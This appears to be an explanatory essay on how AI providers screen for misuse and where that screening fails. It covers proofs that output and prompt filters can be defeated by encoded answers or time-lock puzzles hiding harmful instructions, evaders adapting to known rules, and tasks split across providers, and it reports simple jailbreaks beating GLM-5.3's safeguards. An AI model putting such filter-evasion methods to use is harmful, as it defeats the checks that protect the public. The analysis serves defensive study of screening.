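In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues studied filters that judge a language model's output by its meaning. They first applied a theorem similar to Cohen's to models that write programs, but acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly hold for real computers, which have limited memory.

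Their second proof avoids that problem. Suppose a customer can have the model encode its answer, and the filter must block a forbidden answer in any code the customer can read. Any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden answer in some code. A filter that sees only the text and doesn't know which codes the customer can read would therefore have to block everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code perfectly and that the filter must rule out even the most unlikely explanation. A real filter can rely on probability instead, and it can often read both the request and the answer. Disguising an exchange may also make the model less useful, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

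Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a customer can combine permitted answers to get a forbidden one, even if a filter judges every output correctly. A provider could limit this by allowing only answers from an approved list, but few customers would want such a model. The researchers recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on filters that check prompts much faster than the model can process them. In their construction, a prompt hides a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even for many computers working together. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

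The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. It also requires a model built to look for them, which the researchers admit is contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency) that once seemed purely theoretical, but which attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

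The proof doesn't cover filters that can look inside the model. The probe in Anthropic's weapons filter might detect a harmful instruction once the model has decoded it. A filter that runs long enough could also solve the puzzle itself. But no amount of computing can distinguish two customers who have submitted the same thing.

### When evaders know the rule

The error bound treats the two groups' submissions as fixed, but disguised customers can change theirs once they learn what a provider looks for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, can then change what the Jury sees, though this takes money or effort. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant's original characteristics correctly, so it has to choose a rule that will still work after the change.

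For general costs, the researchers proved that even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Research on the problem is older than this model. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) cites Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 paper *Adversarial Classification*.

Suppose a provider trusts only accounts at least 60 days old, and getting one costs an evader $20. Anyone who expects to gain $100 from access will pay. The rule then catches none of those evaders but still turns away every honest newcomer.

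Honest people can suffer most from a signal that is easy to change, because they don't know they need to change it. Schnell describes a 2023 study of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-written. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to the essays.

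A signal remains informative if honest customers can provide it cheaply and faking it would cost disguised customers more than they expect to gain. The signals available to AI providers differ widely in this respect:

| Signal | What faking it requires |
|---|---|
| A respectable stated purpose | A plausible sentence |
| A phone number | About 10 cents for a British verification code |
| A long, clean record | Months of harmless use, or somebody else's account |
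| A verified identity | Another person's help, or a convincing fake |
| A company's confirmation that it authorized a security test | The intended victim's cooperation |
| No requests for forbidden help | Doing without the help |

Confirmation from the target company is hard to fake only if the provider finds the company's contact details itself. An absence of forbidden requests is also hard to fake, because a customer who needs the model's help with an exploit must eventually ask for it. However, an honest penetration tester must ask for the same help.

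A provider can try to keep its rules secret. Cohen warned that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can make a virus that stays below it, and suggested varying the threshold so that attackers can't easily work it out. But secrecy also hurts honest customers, who can't correct a mistake that nobody explains to them. The rules may not stay secret either, since evaders can learn something from every account that a provider bans or leaves open.

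Even a threshold that attackers know can limit the damage. Cohen noted that a virus has to spread more slowly to stay below it. A threshold can also constrain large-scale distillation. Collecting 151 million exchanges in three months would take about 1,900 accounts in constant use if each averaged 860 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's accounts did at their peak. It would take more than 270,000 accounts if each averaged six a day, as Moonshot's did.

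### Work that no single provider sees

Splitting a task among several providers can leave each one with nothing suspicious to find. In another invented example, one AI company receives questions about a weakness in some software, and a second receives questions about remote access. Honest and disguised customers word these questions identically. All of the disguised customers who ask the first company also ask the second, but only 2% of the honest ones do.

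The distance between the disguised and honest customers is 0 in the first company's records and 0.98 in the combined records. Flagging everyone who asked both companies would catch all the disguised customers and 2% of the honest ones. If one in 1,000 of the customers who asked the first company were disguised, this rule would still flag about 20 honest customers for each disguised one, so a flag would justify only a closer look.

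Sharing records would restore only part of the combined view, because the companies would also have to recognize the same person in both sets. If they managed this half the time, they would catch half of the disguised customers. They would also need to share more than the warnings they already exchange about banned operators. In this example neither company suspects anyone yet, so they would have to compare records of customers who were nearly all honest.

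Providers also can't see what happens to an answer after the customer receives it. A letter asking people to pay for a product in advance can be honest or fraudulent, depending on whether the seller intends to deliver. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

They also construct outputs whose harm depends on something outside the system that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They prove that no efficient filter can separate the harmful ones from the safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The construction is again artificial, and many harmful outputs are much easier to recognize. But the proof shows why a more powerful filter doesn't always help when the harm depends on later events.

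A watermark, a hidden signal in a model's output, could give the provider some outside evidence. Someone who received a fraudulent letter might be able to trace it to a particular model, and the provider could then search its logs for the customer who generated it. This would come too late for the first victims, and it would work only if the provider had kept the logs. Ball and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody could yet build a watermark fully proven to survive editing.

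### Models without a gatekeeper

A disguised customer may not need a provider. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't block requests to a copy on somebody else's computer. If an open model is good enough for the task, refusing the same help through an API prevents little harm.

Screening therefore matters most for capabilities that open models don't have yet. Raschka estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's score on a general index. Barry made a similar comparison using cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers slightly older models.

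| Source | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (best American model) | 177 days |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Raschka's figures are for December 3, 2026. He warns that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public models are still the right comparison for screening, because an ordinary disguised customer can't buy access to a private one.

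It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But in Raschka's data, the general gap has varied without an obvious trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Screening protects a capability only until an open model catches up, although providers of closed models will have newer capabilities to protect as long as those models keep improving. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer hope to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The argument is convincing for abilities that open models already have, but less so for the newest ones, which only closed models have.

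A delay can give defenders time to find vulnerabilities, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

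About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, also had strong abilities of this kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to make its own caution look good, though Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

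The 10,000 vulnerabilities are evidence that a few months' delay can be valuable. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. For some systems, that may take longer than five months.
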